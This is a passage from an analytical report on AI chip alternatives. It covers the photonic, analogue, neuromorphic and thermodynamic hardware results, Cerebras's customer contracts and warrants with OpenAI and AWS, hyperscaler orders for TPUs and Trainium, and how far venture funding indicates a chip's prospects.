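Feldman also said that Cerebras's cloud now uses AMD's GPUs to process prompts, so requests handled this way no longer run entirely on the wafer. With a prompt of 10,000 tokens and an answer of 500, the GPUs would do about 95% of the arithmetic, while the wafer would generate the answer (decode), which takes up most of the user's wait. This split is sensible because the wafer's advantage is in decode. But it means that Cerebras can grow a great deal without replacing GPUs, and that a count of operations can understate how much a chip contributes.

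Cerebras says that Jais 2, an Arabic model developed with partners in the United Arab Emirates, was the first "frontier language model" both trained and served on its systems. The largest version has 70 billion weights, which is substantial for a model trained without GPUs. Cerebras also says that Jais 2 leads among open Arabic models, but the model isn't one of the most capable overall, so it falls short of level 4.

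Groq and SambaNova have also served open models with 70 billion weights or more, and neither is known to have reached level 3. Running a large open model has become a minimum requirement for near alternatives, so it does little to distinguish a company from rivals that failed.

### Lightmatter's photonic processor

No far alternative has a published result comparable to any of these. The most thorough experiment is probably Lightmatter's, published in *Nature* in April 2025. The processor has six chips in one package, including four 128 × 128 photonic arrays (Dumé, 2025, *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers*). Light performs the matrix multiplications, and electronic control chips do the rest. The electronics are a large part of the machine, which has 50 billion transistors and a million photonic components, according to Lightmatter's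 *A New Kind of Computer* (2025).

The arrays together do 131,072 operations per cycle (4 × 128 × 128 × 2), so the reported 65.5 trillion operations a second implies about 500 million cycles a second, compared with nearly 2 billion for a modern GPU. The electronics that supply the inputs and read the outputs evidently limit the speed.

Lightmatter ran the image-recognition network ResNet, the language model BERT and an algorithm that plays Atari games. It changed none of the models, whereas most analogue experiments retrain the network to tolerate errors. The company describes the accuracy as approaching that of 32-bit digital systems. heise online's *First light processors operate AI efficiently* reports that the processor reached 90% of a conventional processor's accuracy on image classification but just under 30% on questions in natural language. A language model that loses 70% of its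 accuracy is of no use to a customer, so the processor reaches level 1 for some networks but not others.

Mario Chemnitz, a photonics researcher at the University of Jena who wasn't involved, calculated that the processor was three times as fast as Nvidia's A100 and ten times as energy-efficient. These ratios follow from the A100's 32-bit peak of 19.5 trillion operations a second at 250 watts. But Lightmatter's figure is for a 16-bit format in which groups of numbers share a scale. The A100, a GPU from 2020, has a 16-bit peak of 312 trillion operations a second, which is nearly five times Lightmatter's figure and about 1.5 times as much per watt. Chemnitz also pointed out that the paper discloses too little for a conclusive judgement and that the accuracy is still inadequate.

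Lightmatter began its own account of the result by saying that the problem to solve today is connecting millions of chips, and that it is fully committed to solving it. The people who knew the processor best were investing in optical links, and that decision should count as evidence at least as much as the paper does.

### Language models partly in light

In 2024, Optics & Photonics News reported that Q.ANT let users try its photonic chip online with a network that recognised handwritten digits. By June 2026, Q.ANT was showing a recurrent network and a diffusion model, the type that generates images. On 17 November it presented its NPU Gen 2+ processor, which ran a language model together with an AMD GPU. Q.ANT (2026) says that an optical Fourier transform replaced a computationally intensive attention layer, and that no large language model had run with optics before.

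A Fourier transform rewrites a sequence as a sum of waves. Every output depends on every input, so the transform can mix information between tokens as attention does, though in a fixed way. In 2021, Google researchers replaced attention with this transform in a model named FNet. It kept 92 to 97% of BERT's accuracy and trained 80% faster on GPUs. So a developer can drop attention and get most of the saving in compute without any photonic hardware. The transform itself takes little compute on a GPU, because a fast algorithm for it has existed since the 1960s.

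Q.ANT didn't publish the model's size, its accuracy or the share of operations done with light, but the share can be estimated for a model like Llama2-7B with one attention layer replaced by a Fourier transform. For a text of 2,048 tokens, the weights require about 27 trillion operations. The Fourier transform takes about 0.5 billion with the fast algorithm, or 0.002% of the total, and about 69 billion, or 0.25%, if counted as the full matrix multiplication done with light. The company could truthfully publish either percentage. Replacing more layers would raise both, but the GPU would still do nearly all the work.

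The demonstration shows that the chip can exchange data with a GPU while a language model runs, which a co-processor must be able to do. But *ИИ-модель запустили на оптическом процессоре* (2026) notes that Q.ANT's announcement gave no comparative figures for speed or energy.

Q.ANT's claim to be first depends on the wording. Lumai (2026), a spin-off from the University of Oxford, had announced in April that its Iris Nova server ran Llama models with 8 and 70 billion weights in real time. The 70-billion-weight model is by far the largest that anyone claims to have run with optical hardware. Lumai calls the server a hybrid, in which an optical engine performs "core mathematical operations" and digital processors handle control and software. At the launch, Lumai did not report the models' accuracy, their speed in tokens per second, or the share of the computation done optically. Potential customers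 could measure these themselves, because Lumai offers the server for evaluation.

According to Lumai's *A first for optical compute* (2026), the optical engine handles the heavy matrix computation, so it could do a large share of the server's computation. Lumai considers the server best suited to prefill, which is limited by arithmetic rather than memory.

University groups disclose much more about much smaller models. In *General-Purpose Photonic Computing Primitive for Contemporary Artificial Intelligence*, Ning, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran a language model with 25.8 million weights. They first trained the model with a simulation of the chip's errors, then used the chip only for the two matrix products inside attention, at 5-bit precision. The text stayed on topic but drifted in meaning and contained grammatical mistakes, as one would expect from such a small model on any hardware. Each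 cell of the prototype does four multiplications every 80 microseconds, so one cell would need about 37 hours to do the multiplications for a single token of Llama2-7B.

Ning and colleagues expect far higher speeds from faster modulators. They project 4.6 trillion operations per second per watt when both matrices keep changing, as in attention, and 9.5 trillion when one stays fixed. Nvidia's B200, which is already on sale, is rated at about 9 trillion with 4-bit numbers, so the projected efficiency is at best about the same, mainly because of the converters.

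Ren and colleagues used a 16 × 16 optical chip to perform all the main matrix products of BERT-mini, a four-layer network, including those in attention. The optical version sorted news articles into four categories with 90.5% accuracy, against 93.0% for the electronic version. The published scores for the categories are all multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 articles in each. The gap would then be five articles out of 200, too few to measure the loss in accuracy precisely. The chip holds 256 weights at a time, and the standard BERT-mini has about 3.1 million in its layers, so one pass through the model requires about 12,300 reloads.

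The same chip also performed the three matrix products used in training, but only for a two-layer network learning a toy logic problem from 200 examples. An electronic controller assembled the gradients and updated the weights. There was no measurable drift in a two-hour test, but a frontier training run lasts weeks or months. The result is an advance for photonics, but it also indicates that photonic hardware is still far from level 4.

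A chip can work with PyTorch and still be small. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) describes a processor that is connected to PyTorch and mounted in a standard rack. It has nine inputs and three outputs, so it does 27 multiplications at a time.

### The largest models on each far alternative

IBM has the best-documented large result for analogue in-memory hardware. In 2023 its researchers reported in *Nature* that they had put a speech-transcription network with 45 million weights on five chips. The word error rate rose from about 7.5% to 9.3%. Ordinary software handled many of the steps between the matrix products.

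The largest model for neuromorphic hardware is a language model with 370 million weights that researchers adapted to Intel's Loihi 2 in 2025. Its architecture avoids most matrix multiplication. The researchers reported that rounding the weights caused no loss of accuracy, but this was relative to the unrounded model, not the best GPU model of the same size. Their speed and energy results were preliminary.

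Two larger "brain-inspired" systems are easy to confuse with this one. IBM has served a language model with 8 billion weights on its NorthPole chips, but NorthPole is a digital chip with on-chip memory and no spikes, so this report classes it as a near alternative. SpikingBrain, a Chinese family of models with up to 76 billion weights, uses spikes, but its developers trained it on GPUs.

Thermodynamic hardware is at a much earlier stage. Normal Computing's published prototype had eight coupled circuits, which drew random samples and inverted 8 × 8 matrices. Extropic's best-known results, on small pictures of clothing, come mostly from simulations of future chips. No language model is known to have run on a physical thermodynamic chip.

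| Hardware and model | Weights | Share of the work on the device | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photonic: Lumai, Llama 70B | 70 billion | Undisclosed; hybrid | Undisclosed |
| Photonic: Q.ANT, language model | Undisclosed | Fourier transform only; probably far below 1% | Undisclosed |
| Photonic: Lightmatter, ResNet and BERT | At most 340 million, the size of the largest standard BERT | Matrix multiplication | About 10% on images, 70% on language questions |
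| Photonic: Ning and colleagues, text generator | 25.8 million | Two products in attention | No figure for text; 1 to 2 points on images |
| Photonic: Ren and colleagues, BERT-mini | About 11 million | All main matrix products | 2.5 points |
| Analogue in-memory: IBM, speech transcription | 45 million | Nearly all stored weights, on five chips | 1.8 points more word errors |
| Neuromorphic: Loihi 2, language model | 370 million | Whole model in principle; preliminary results | None from rounding, but an altered architecture |
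| Thermodynamic: Normal Computing, eight circuits | No language model | Sampling and small matrix inversion | Not applicable |

The photonic rows give less detail for larger models. Lumai and Q.ANT may have good results that they share only with customers, but the largest model with a published accuracy on photonic hardware is still hundreds of times smaller than Llama 70B. A claim to run a large model, without a published accuracy, is easy to make because a hybrid machine can run any model that its digital half can run.

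A fully documented end-to-end run of an 8-billion-weight model on photonic or analogue hardware would be a significant result, because several companies have tried and none has succeeded. It would put the technology firmly at level 1 for language models, but reaching level 3 could still take years. Near alternatives had far fewer physical problems to solve, yet most have not gone from running a first large model to serving a major developer's traffic, and those that have took one to several years.

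### A checklist for the next announcement

1. **Which model is it?** A name and a number of weights allow others to compare. "A large language model" doesn't. If the company altered or retrained the model, the right comparison is the best GPU model at the same accuracy.
2. **What share of the operations did the new device do, and how did the company count them?** For a hybrid, the most useful test is to run the same system with the new chip switched off. If the GPU alone is as fast and uses no more energy, the chip contributed nothing.
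3. **How much accuracy did it lose, and on how many examples?** A language task is more informative than image recognition. Lightmatter's processor did well on one and badly on the other.
4. **Did it do prefill, decode or both, and for how many users at once?** A chip that does only one can still sell well, but its owner has to buy something else for the other.
5. **If the claim is about training, did the run start from random weights?** The company should also give the number of chips, the length of the run and the number of interruptions. A run of a few hours on one machine avoids nearly everything that makes training hard.
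6. **Can an outsider send it a prompt today?** Cerebras allowed this in August 2025. A demonstration at a trade fair lets the company choose the prompt.
7. **Whose traffic does it carry?** A developer's own commercial model counts for more than an open one, and an outage report that mentions the chip counts for more than a press release.

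## Purchases and joint design agreements by large buyers

Before paying for a new chip, large buyers can run their own models on it, study the supplier's plans and negotiate penalties, so an order can reflect knowledge that outsiders lack. But news reports use the word "deal" for anything from a joint press release to a paid delivery.

### From partnership statement to repeat order

| Commitment | Who is bound | Cost of walking away | Where an outsider can check |
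|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership statement | Nobody | Some embarrassment | Only the press release |
| Letter of intent | Usually nobody, except to keep the talks secret | Legal fees and lost time | Rarely anywhere, unless it leaks or a listed company reports it |
| Pilot | The supplier, to provide a few machines | The engineers' time | Test results, if either side publishes them |
| Capacity contract | Both sides, on conditions | For the buyer, fees for capacity it doesn't use; for the supplier, credits or loss of the contract | Remaining performance obligations in the accounts, and contracts filed with the regulator |
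| Delivered and paid systems | The buyer has already paid | The price, minus any resale value | Revenue, unpaid bills and the largest customers' shares of sales |
| Repeat order | The buyer, for a second time | The same, but the buyer now knows how well the hardware works | The same customer's share of revenue over several years |

Companies listed in the United States report their remaining performance obligations, often called the backlog, which are revenue that customers have contracted for but the company hasn't yet earned. They also often have to file their most important contracts. BamSEC, a search service for such filings, lists a supply agreement and two purchase orders among the documents Cerebras filed before it went public, with confidential parts of the agreement removed. Most makers of far alternatives are private and file neither backlog figures nor contracts, so outsiders have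 to rely on the companies' own claims about orders.

A company with a weak chip can get the first three commitments almost as easily as one with a strong chip. Even a trial by a hyperscaler, one of the few companies that run the largest cloud data centres, may not lead to lasting use. Microsoft invested in Graphcore and offered its chips to some cloud customers in 2019, but British newspapers reported three years later that Microsoft had dropped the chips.

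The best-known letter of intent for a far alternative also led to no known purchase. Wired reported in December 2023 that OpenAI had signed one in 2019 to buy $51 million of chips from Rain, a San Francisco start-up developing neuromorphic hardware. The letter wasn't binding, and Rain had no product to deliver. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had personally invested more than $1 million in the company. In 2025 Rain failed to raise a planned $150 million and looked for a buyer.

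OpenAI was an expert buyer, but it could sign the letter without first deciding whether the chip would work. Altman's investment also gave OpenAI a possible reason to sign that was unrelated to the hardware. A letter of intent that falls through is also only weak evidence against a chip. In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion as OpenAI installed Nvidia systems. Five months later Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion on different terms, even though its chips were known to work.

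### Cerebras's customers before OpenAI

Cerebras is the most useful case for comparing promises with deliveries, because it went public in May 2026 and now has to publish its accounts. Its prospectus (Cerebras, 2026) reports revenue of $24.6 million in 2022, $78.7 million in 2023, $290.3 million in 2024 and $510.0 million in 2025. Most of it came from two customers in Abu Dhabi, the technology group G42 and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), which the accounts list as related parties. The amounts below are calculated from the percentages in the prospectus.

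| Revenue ($ million) | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | 247 | 122 |
| MBZUAI | Included below, if any | 316 |
| Everyone else | 44 | 71 |
| Total | 290 | 510 |

The two customers supplied 86% of revenue in 2025. They kept buying for several years, which is enough for level 2 (paid niche use), but their orders are weaker evidence than similar orders from independent companies. G42 has been an investor in Cerebras, and both customers paid for systems in advance, which helped fund production. The United Arab Emirates has a national AI strategy and may value a close relationship with an American chipmaker for reasons other than speed or price. At the end of 2025, MBZUAI accounted for 77.9% of what customers owed Cerebras, so some of the revenue was not yet cash.

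In *Cerebras S-1 Teardown*, Burke (2026) considers this concentration the most glaring risk in the company's filing and adds that revenue from customers billed in the United States fell by 34% in 2025, from $282.7 million to $187.6 million. The second point is weaker than it sounds because the fall mainly reflects lower sales to G42. Customers billed in the United States accounted for 97% of revenue in 2024, when G42 alone accounted for 85%, so most of G42's purchases must have been billed there. Revenue from customers other than the two in Abu Dhabi grew by at least 64%, though only to $71 million.

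### The OpenAI contract

OpenAI signed a contract with Cerebras in December 2025 and announced it in January. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026) put its value at more than $10 billion, citing people familiar with the matter. Cerebras's prospectus lists more than $20 billion for the same 750 megawatts. Early estimates of a contract's value can evidently be wrong by a factor of two, so the backlog in the supplier's accounts is a better figure to follow.

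According to Cerebras, OpenAI must buy the 750 megawatts in portions that start between 2026 and 2028, each for three or four years. OpenAI can buy another 1,250 megawatts by the end of 2030, for a total of 2 gigawatts. Contracts for dedicated capacity are generally "take-or-pay", meaning the customer pays whether or not it uses the machines. OpenAI can end part or all of the agreement if Cerebras delivers too late or the service fails too often.

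The contract is worth about 40 times Cerebras's 2025 revenue, but it matters much less to OpenAI. It covers 750 megawatts, equal to 2.5% of the roughly 30 gigawatts of computing that Altman said in October 2025 OpenAI had committed to. OpenAI had also agreed to buy 6 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs and to develop 10 gigawatts of its own accelerators with Broadcom, so being wrong about one supplier would do it limited harm. The contract shows that OpenAI expects very fast decode to be worth paying for, but not that it expects to run most of its traffic on wafer-scale chips.

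OpenAI also lent Cerebras $1 billion at 6% interest and received a warrant, a right to buy shares at a set price. The warrant covers 33,445,026 shares at $0.00001 each, so OpenAI would pay about $334 for all of them. It can buy the shares only as they "vest", when certain conditions are met:

| Condition | Shares | Part of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras receives the loan (done in January 2026) | 4,459,337 | 13% |
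| Cerebras's market value passes $40 billion, or OpenAI pays certain fees, whichever comes first | 5,574,171 | 17% |
| Agreed delivery dates for capacity, with the last shares vesting only if OpenAI buys all 2 gigawatts | 23,411,518 | 70% |

Only 70% of the warrant vests as OpenAI buys capacity, although news summaries usually describe all of it that way. The first 13% vested in return for the loan, and the next 17% can vest on the share price alone. Techzine's *Cerebras stock drops 10 percent as margins fall short of rivals* (2026) puts the company's market value after its first day of trading at $95 billion. The test uses a 30-day average price, so the second portion may well have vested within weeks.

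### Customer, lender and shareholder

The warrant is in effect a discount whose size depends on the share price. If the 70% vests in proportion to capacity, OpenAI would receive about 8.8 million shares for the committed 750 megawatts, in addition to the 10 million in the first two portions. At the offer price of $185, these 18.8 million shares would be worth $3.5 billion, or 17% of a $20 billion contract. At the closing price of $97.75 on 12 November 2026, they would be worth $1.8 billion, or 9%. The shares were worth less when the two companies signed, so OpenAI probably expected a smaller discount.

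A discount of this size makes the order easier to place but can't explain it, because OpenAI still has to pay more than four-fifths of the price. OpenAI's financial stake in Cerebras's apparent success is a harder problem. Each $10 rise in the share price adds $334 million to the value of the full warrant, and the shares that vested with the loan were worth $825 million at the offer price, nearly as much as the loan itself. OpenAI therefore has a financial reason to praise the chip and announce new uses for it, whatever it thinks of the hardware.

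The loan has a similar effect, since OpenAI is helping to finance the capacity it will rent from Cerebras. If Cerebras repays by delivering computing capacity, OpenAI waives the interest, which is about $60 million a year on the full amount. If the contract ends for almost any reason other than a serious breach by OpenAI, OpenAI can take control of the remaining money and may demand immediate repayment. Burke warns that missed deliveries could trigger this and destabilise Cerebras.

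There is a good case that these terms are ordinary. Suppliers often need money before they can deliver, and a customer that needs the product may be the best lender. Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras shares plunge nearly 20% after missing earnings expectations* (2026) explains that Cerebras used to sell machines that buyers housed and powered themselves, but now has to pay for the machines and the data centre long before a cloud customer pays to use them. Established suppliers also give warrants to customers. In October 2025 AMD, whose GPUs were already in wide use, gave OpenAI a warrant on up to 160 million shares alongside OpenAI's 6-gigawatt order. The accounting rules sensibly require Cerebras to subtract the cost of its customer warrants from reported revenue, as it would a price cut.

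On balance, the terms make OpenAI's order from Cerebras somewhat weaker evidence than an unsubsidised order of the same size, but much stronger evidence than a letter of intent. The loan may strengthen the evidence. A customer that pays only on delivery loses little if the supplier fails, but OpenAI risked up to $1 billion on Cerebras's ability to deliver, and would have been less willing to do so if its tests had gone badly. However, the loan is secured, and the shares compensate OpenAI for much of the risk.

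Cerebras's arrangement with Amazon is easier to interpret. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, signed a term sheet in March 2026 that includes a binding multi-year lease, and received a warrant to buy 2.7 million Cerebras shares at $100 each. The shares vest mainly as Amazon makes purchases far larger than the initial lease. At November's closing price of $97.75, exercising the warrant would have lost money, so it was a much weaker inducement than OpenAI's nearly free shares.

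### Contracted and delivered revenue

Cerebras reported a backlog of $26.1 billion in remaining performance obligations at the end of September 2026. Its third-quarter revenue under standard accounting rules was $210.8 million, according to *Cerebras Quartalszahlen*. At that rate, the company would take about 31 years to earn the whole backlog. It would take 28 years at the rate of its preferred "core" revenue, which was $230.9 million and leaves out warrant deductions and the data-centre costs it passes on to customers.

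Both figures show how much growth is still needed, but they are not forecasts, because the contract is meant to grow as data centres open. Cerebras expects core revenue of about $320 million in the fourth quarter. Cerebras (2026) said in its second-quarter results that it planned to more than triple revenue in 2027, which would bring in roughly $2.85 billion. Even if all of that came from the existing backlog, about $23 billion would remain for later years. The last portions of the OpenAI contract could run until 2032, so Cerebras would have to earn an average of about $4.6 billion a year from 2028 to 2032, nearly five times its expected revenue for 2026.

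OpenAI has probably received no more than about a tenth of the contracted capacity, based on a rough estimate from the contract price and Cerebras's revenue. At $20 billion for 750 megawatts over three or four years, a megawatt costs $6.7 million to $8.9 million a year. Cerebras's core cloud and services revenue was $144.9 million in the third quarter, an annual rate of about $580 million. If all of that had come from OpenAI at the average price, it would have paid for about 65 to 87 megawatts. The real amount is probably lower, since Cerebras has other cloud customers.

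Cerebras acknowledged in its quarterly report that by the end of September it had provided less capacity than agreed, and that delays could continue into parts of 2027, according to *Cerebras Quartalszahlen*. OpenAI has been earning credits since 1 October, and each day of delay shortens the term of the affected portion. Finance chief Bob Komin says the credits are relatively small, and Cerebras has already subtracted the expected amount from its backlog. Chief executive Feldman blames the delays on a shortage of land, power connections and finished buildings, not chips.

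The rest of the evidence mostly fits this explanation. *Cerebras stock falls as a building shortage bites* (Dina, 2026) reported in June that a lack of data-centre space was already reducing margins. Cerebras has secured about 700 megawatts for delivery by the end of 2027, and the first new capacity was due in December 2026, according to *CBRS Q3 Earnings Beat Estimates, Revenues Rise on Strong Cloud Growth* (Zacks, 2026). Start-ups with other chips have given the same reason for missing their targets. Groq, which had received a $1.5 billion commitment from Saudi Arabia in early 2025, reportedly cut its revenue forecast for that year from over $2 billion to $500 million and blamed a lack of data-centre capacity. Companies can also use a real shortage as an excuse, because outsiders can't easily tell how many finished machines are waiting for a building.

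Techzine reports that Cerebras responded to the shortage by temporarily renting back some of its own systems from an existing client. This lowered its second-quarter gross margin by about five percentage points, according to Webull (2026). The arrangement shows that cloud customers wanted more capacity than Cerebras had, but also that a client had paid for machines it could spare, at least at the right price. Systems that have been delivered and paid for are therefore good evidence that a customer wanted to own the hardware, but weaker evidence that the customer uses all of it.

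The next two quarters should give a clearer measure of demand for Cerebras's products. The company expects cloud revenue to stay about flat in the fourth quarter, so its forecast implies hardware sales of around $175 million, twice the third-quarter figure, which was down 11% from a year earlier. Meeting the forecast would show that customers still want to buy machines outright, especially if the accounts list buyers outside Abu Dhabi. If delays give OpenAI the right to end part of its contract and it chooses not to, that will be better evidence of demand than the original signing, because OpenAI will by then have used the service for a year.

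### Microsoft, Oracle, AWS and AMD

Three cloud companies have agreed to offer Cerebras's hardware. When Cerebras went public in May 2026, it and AWS had a term sheet but still had to negotiate a full agreement, according to the Cerebras prospectus. Oracle signed in October 2026 and expects to begin in the summer of 2027. Microsoft's agreement became public with the third-quarter results in November, and Cerebras CEO Andrew Feldman expects the first revenue from it early in 2027. None of the three had announced a full commercial launch by November, so the agreements are still capacity contracts at most.

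The contracts with Oracle and Microsoft could not have affected Cerebras's backlog figure of about $26 billion, which is for 30 September. Oracle signed after that date, and Microsoft signed in about mid-October, according to Feldman. The small rise in the backlog, from about $25 billion, is therefore not evidence that the contracts are small, though Wheatley (2026), in *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*, writes that it did little to settle concerns that they are. The figure for the end of December will be the first that can reflect their size. Komin has called Oracle's contract large but has not given an amount.

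Even large contracts wouldn't show that Cerebras is taking business from GPUs. Cerebras's cloud already uses AMD's GPUs for prefill, and AWS plans to use its own Trainium chips the same way. SiliconANGLE's *AI chip developer Cerebras Systems files to go public* (2026) reports that, in its filings, Cerebras describes its planned role as the "engine for decode while other systems handle prefill". So each wafer sold for such a system also creates demand for another company's accelerators. Burke notes that AMD took part in Cerebras's funding round in February 2026, which makes it a supplier, an investor and a competitor.

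The division makes technical sense. Cerebras expects it to produce up to five times as many tokens per megawatt, Zacks reports. If buildings and power are the main limits, such a gain would be worth more to the company than cheaper chips. But the division makes purchases harder to interpret, because a contract measured in megawatts doesn't show how many will power wafers and how many the GPUs beside them. Someone counting orders to see whether GPUs are being displaced should therefore count both kinds of hardware in the finished system.

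According to the prospectus, the OpenAI contract also forbids Cerebras from selling certain products and services to named competitors of OpenAI. If one of those competitors never buys a wafer, that isn't evidence that it tested the hardware and found it lacking. The AWS term sheet also has exclusivity terms. A chipmaker with little capacity may reasonably agree to such terms with its first large customers, but outsiders can then infer less from which other companies buy.

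### Purchases of TPUs and Trainium

The orders for Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium are much larger, and more of the hardware has been delivered. In October 2025, Anthropic announced that it would use up to one million TPUs, worth tens of billions of dollars, with more than a gigawatt of capacity coming online in 2026. In December, Broadcom told investors that Anthropic had ordered $10 billion of TPU racks and then another $11 billion. The table lists the largest commitments that these buyers had announced, or that news outlets had reported, by April 2026.

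| Buyer and chip | Commitment | Money from the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, TPU | More than 1 gigawatt in 2026 and about 3.5 gigawatts more from 2027 | Google already owned part of Anthropic and agreed to invest up to $40 billion more |
| Anthropic, Trainium | Over $100 billion on AWS technology in ten years, for up to 5 gigawatts | Amazon had invested $8 billion and agreed to up to $25 billion more |
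| OpenAI, Trainium | About 2 gigawatts | Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion, most of it on conditions |
| Meta, TPU | A rental agreement over several years, reportedly worth billions of dollars | None known |
| OpenAI, Cerebras | 750 megawatts, worth over $20 billion | Warrant on 33.4 million shares; OpenAI lent Cerebras $1 billion |

Several of these figures are maximums or depend on conditions. When Broadcom disclosed the 3.5 gigawatts in a regulatory filing, it said that Anthropic's use of the capacity would depend on Anthropic's continued commercial success. A buyer with lower revenue than expected may take far less than the announced amount, even if it is satisfied with the chip.

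Google and Amazon mostly help their customers by investing in them, whereas Cerebras offers its own shares. Both arrangements make purchases harder to interpret. If a supplier invests $10 billion in a developer that then spends $10 billion on the supplier's chips, the two announcements together represent much less than $20 billion of new money. An investor may also require the developer to use its chips. However, Google's and Amazon's investments cover only part of Anthropic's commitments, and Anthropic has an alternative in Nvidia's GPUs, which it also uses.

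Meta's agreement is probably the best evidence in the table for its size. Google isn't known to have a stake in Meta, and the two compete for advertising, so Meta had good reasons to buy elsewhere. Meta reportedly uses TorchTPU in production, which suggests that it is past the trial stage. The contract's exact value isn't public.

TPUs have also been delivered and put to use. Anthropic placed its second order of racks within months of the first, and its 2025 bug report shows that TPUs were already serving its users. Broadcom's shipments include the many TPUs that Google keeps for itself, so they don't measure outside purchases alone. But they are large enough to show that Broadcom can produce the hardware in the quantities the contracts require, which Cerebras has yet to show it can do.

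These orders would have given different amounts of warning. Google already trained and served its own models on TPUs, so Anthropic's large orders came after the chip had reached level 4 (training a frontier model) and were a leading indicator only of the TPU's success with outside customers. OpenAI's order for Cerebras came before the wafer had clearly reached level 3 (serving frontier models at scale), so it could still turn out to be a leading indicator. Some outside experts changed their minds about the wafer at about the same time. In *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please*, a SemiAnalysis article from May 2026, Xie, Nanos, Kan and others (2026) say that until about six months earlier they had thought the wafer had serious technical weaknesses. The contract may have been one reason they changed their minds, so their approval shouldn't count as fully independent evidence.

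### Joint design

In a joint design agreement, a model developer and a chipmaker change their plans to suit each other. The developer can choose layer sizes, number formats and the amount of stored text to make the model run well on a particular chip. The chipmaker can change the memory, links or arithmetic units of its next chip to suit future models. According to the Cerebras prospectus, OpenAI and Cerebras have agreed to design future models for future Cerebras hardware.

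A memory calculation shows why this could matter. Burke says that a model with 2 trillion weights can be divided across 23 of Cerebras's current wafers. Each wafer holds 44 gigabytes, so 23 hold 1,012 gigabytes. The weights wouldn't fit at 8 bits each. At 4 bits each, they take up 1,000 gigabytes, which leaves 12 gigabytes for the KV cache of all users together, very little for a busy service.

The developer could reduce the problem by building a model that has fewer weights, stores less for each token, or loses almost no accuracy with 4-bit weights. Cerebras could add on-chip memory or faster connections to outside memory. Each side's best choice depends on the other's, and both have to choose long before they can test the result.

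A joint design agreement requires the buyer to reveal its plans for future models, which would be valuable to rivals that use the same supplier, and to assign engineers who could be improving its models on GPUs. A model designed for one chip may also leave much of another chip's capacity unused, as OpenAI's gpt-oss models do on the TPU, so the buyer loses bargaining power and has fewer alternatives if the supplier fails.

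The chipmaker also takes a risk, because it releases a new chip only every year or two and features added for one customer take up space that might have gone to features for others. According to Zacks, Cerebras's fourth-generation system is close to full production and its fifth is due in early summer 2027. Cerebras probably fixed most of the design choices for both before OpenAI could learn much from using the current systems at scale.

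Joint design can be stronger evidence than an order because the buyer can recover less of what it puts in. A buyer can often resell machines, rent out spare capacity or receive shares that cover part of the price, but it can't resell a year of its engineers' time or a model that runs well only on an abandoned chip. It loses much more of that investment if the chip fails, and in Spence's model this difference makes a signal informative. A chip also takes about two or three years to go from the first plans to volume production, so serious joint design work could precede a large order by a year or more.

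However, a statement about joint design is as easy to make as any other partnership statement. The prospectus doesn't say how many people OpenAI has assigned to the work or whether OpenAI would owe anything if it stopped. The first visible product is Codex-Spark, a small coding model that produces more than 1,000 tokens a second and that Cerebras says the two companies launched together. A small model for one service is a modest commitment. OpenAI would give much stronger evidence of commitment if it designed its main model to suit the wafer and accepted that the model would cost more to run on GPUs.

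Outsiders can look for public evidence of real joint work. An open-weight model's dimensions are public, so a chip engineer can check which hardware they suit. Published code may show the buyer's engineers writing kernels for the chip. Anthropic's joint work is better documented than OpenAI's. In November 2024, Anthropic said its engineers were writing low-level kernels for Trainium and working on future generations with the Amazon team that designs the chip. Very large deployments followed, including the cluster of nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips. This is only one case, and Amazon was already a major investor in Anthropic, but the joint work came before most of the growth in use.

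### Orders for far alternatives

No hyperscaler is publicly known to have placed a binding order for photonic, analogue in-memory, neuromorphic or thermodynamic processors. The most advanced public commitments are smaller or come from other kinds of buyer, such as Neurophos's planned pilot with Terakraft, Lumai's evaluation servers and Lightelligence's sales to researchers. OpenAI's non-binding letter to Rain was for more money than any of these companies has reported in processor sales.

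In December 2025 the American chip company Marvell agreed to buy Celestial AI, a start-up that makes optical connections for AI chips. Marvell also gave Amazon a warrant on its shares that vests as Amazon buys the optical products. The warrant gives Amazon a financial incentive to buy photonics, but the products move data between digital chips and don't compute with light, so orders for them aren't evidence that an alternative to digital computing is becoming competitive.

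Private orders may exist, but a start-up would have a strong reason to ask to announce one, because even a small binding order from Amazon, Google or Microsoft would help it raise money. Hyperscalers may also develop such hardware themselves. Microsoft researchers published results from their own analogue optical computer in 2025.

The first order of this kind would deserve close attention if it specified a minimum payment, a delivery date and a number of processors, and if the buyer received few or no shares in return. Even then, deployment could take years. Cerebras delivered its first systems in 2020 and its second generation in 2022, but signed its contract with OpenAI only at the end of 2025 and has yet to deliver most of that capacity. A far alternative that delivered its first pilot systems in 2027 and took equally long would sign a comparable contract in about 2032. It could move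 faster, because Cerebras spent several of those years waiting for demand for fast inference. But it would have to solve accuracy and manufacturing problems that Cerebras mostly avoided because it makes digital chips.

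## Venture funding, acquisitions and government programmes

A chip start-up usually spends years and tens of millions of dollars before it has anything to sell. Venture capital funds provide most of this money, governments provide some, and larger chipmakers sometimes buy the company. Most of these payments are announced, so they are among the easiest indicators to track.

### What a funding round measures

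A venture fund can reasonably invest in a company that it thinks will probably fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fund pays $100 million for 20% of a start-up and that later rounds shrink its share to 10%. If success means that the company ends up worth $20 billion, the fund's share would be worth $2 billion, so the fund breaks even on average at a 5% chance of success. If the fund could have earned 15% a year elsewhere, its $100 million would have grown to $306 million in eight years, and the start-up would need about a 15% chance of success to match that.

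The terms of the deal can lower this figure. Funds usually get preferred shares, whose holders are repaid first if the company is sold cheaply. If a failure still returns half of the $100 million, a 13% chance of success is enough. For the fund, "success" also includes a sale to a larger rival, whether or not the rival ever ships the chip. The price reflects the views of the most optimistic investors, because a company that thirty funds turned down can still announce a funding round with the one that accepted.

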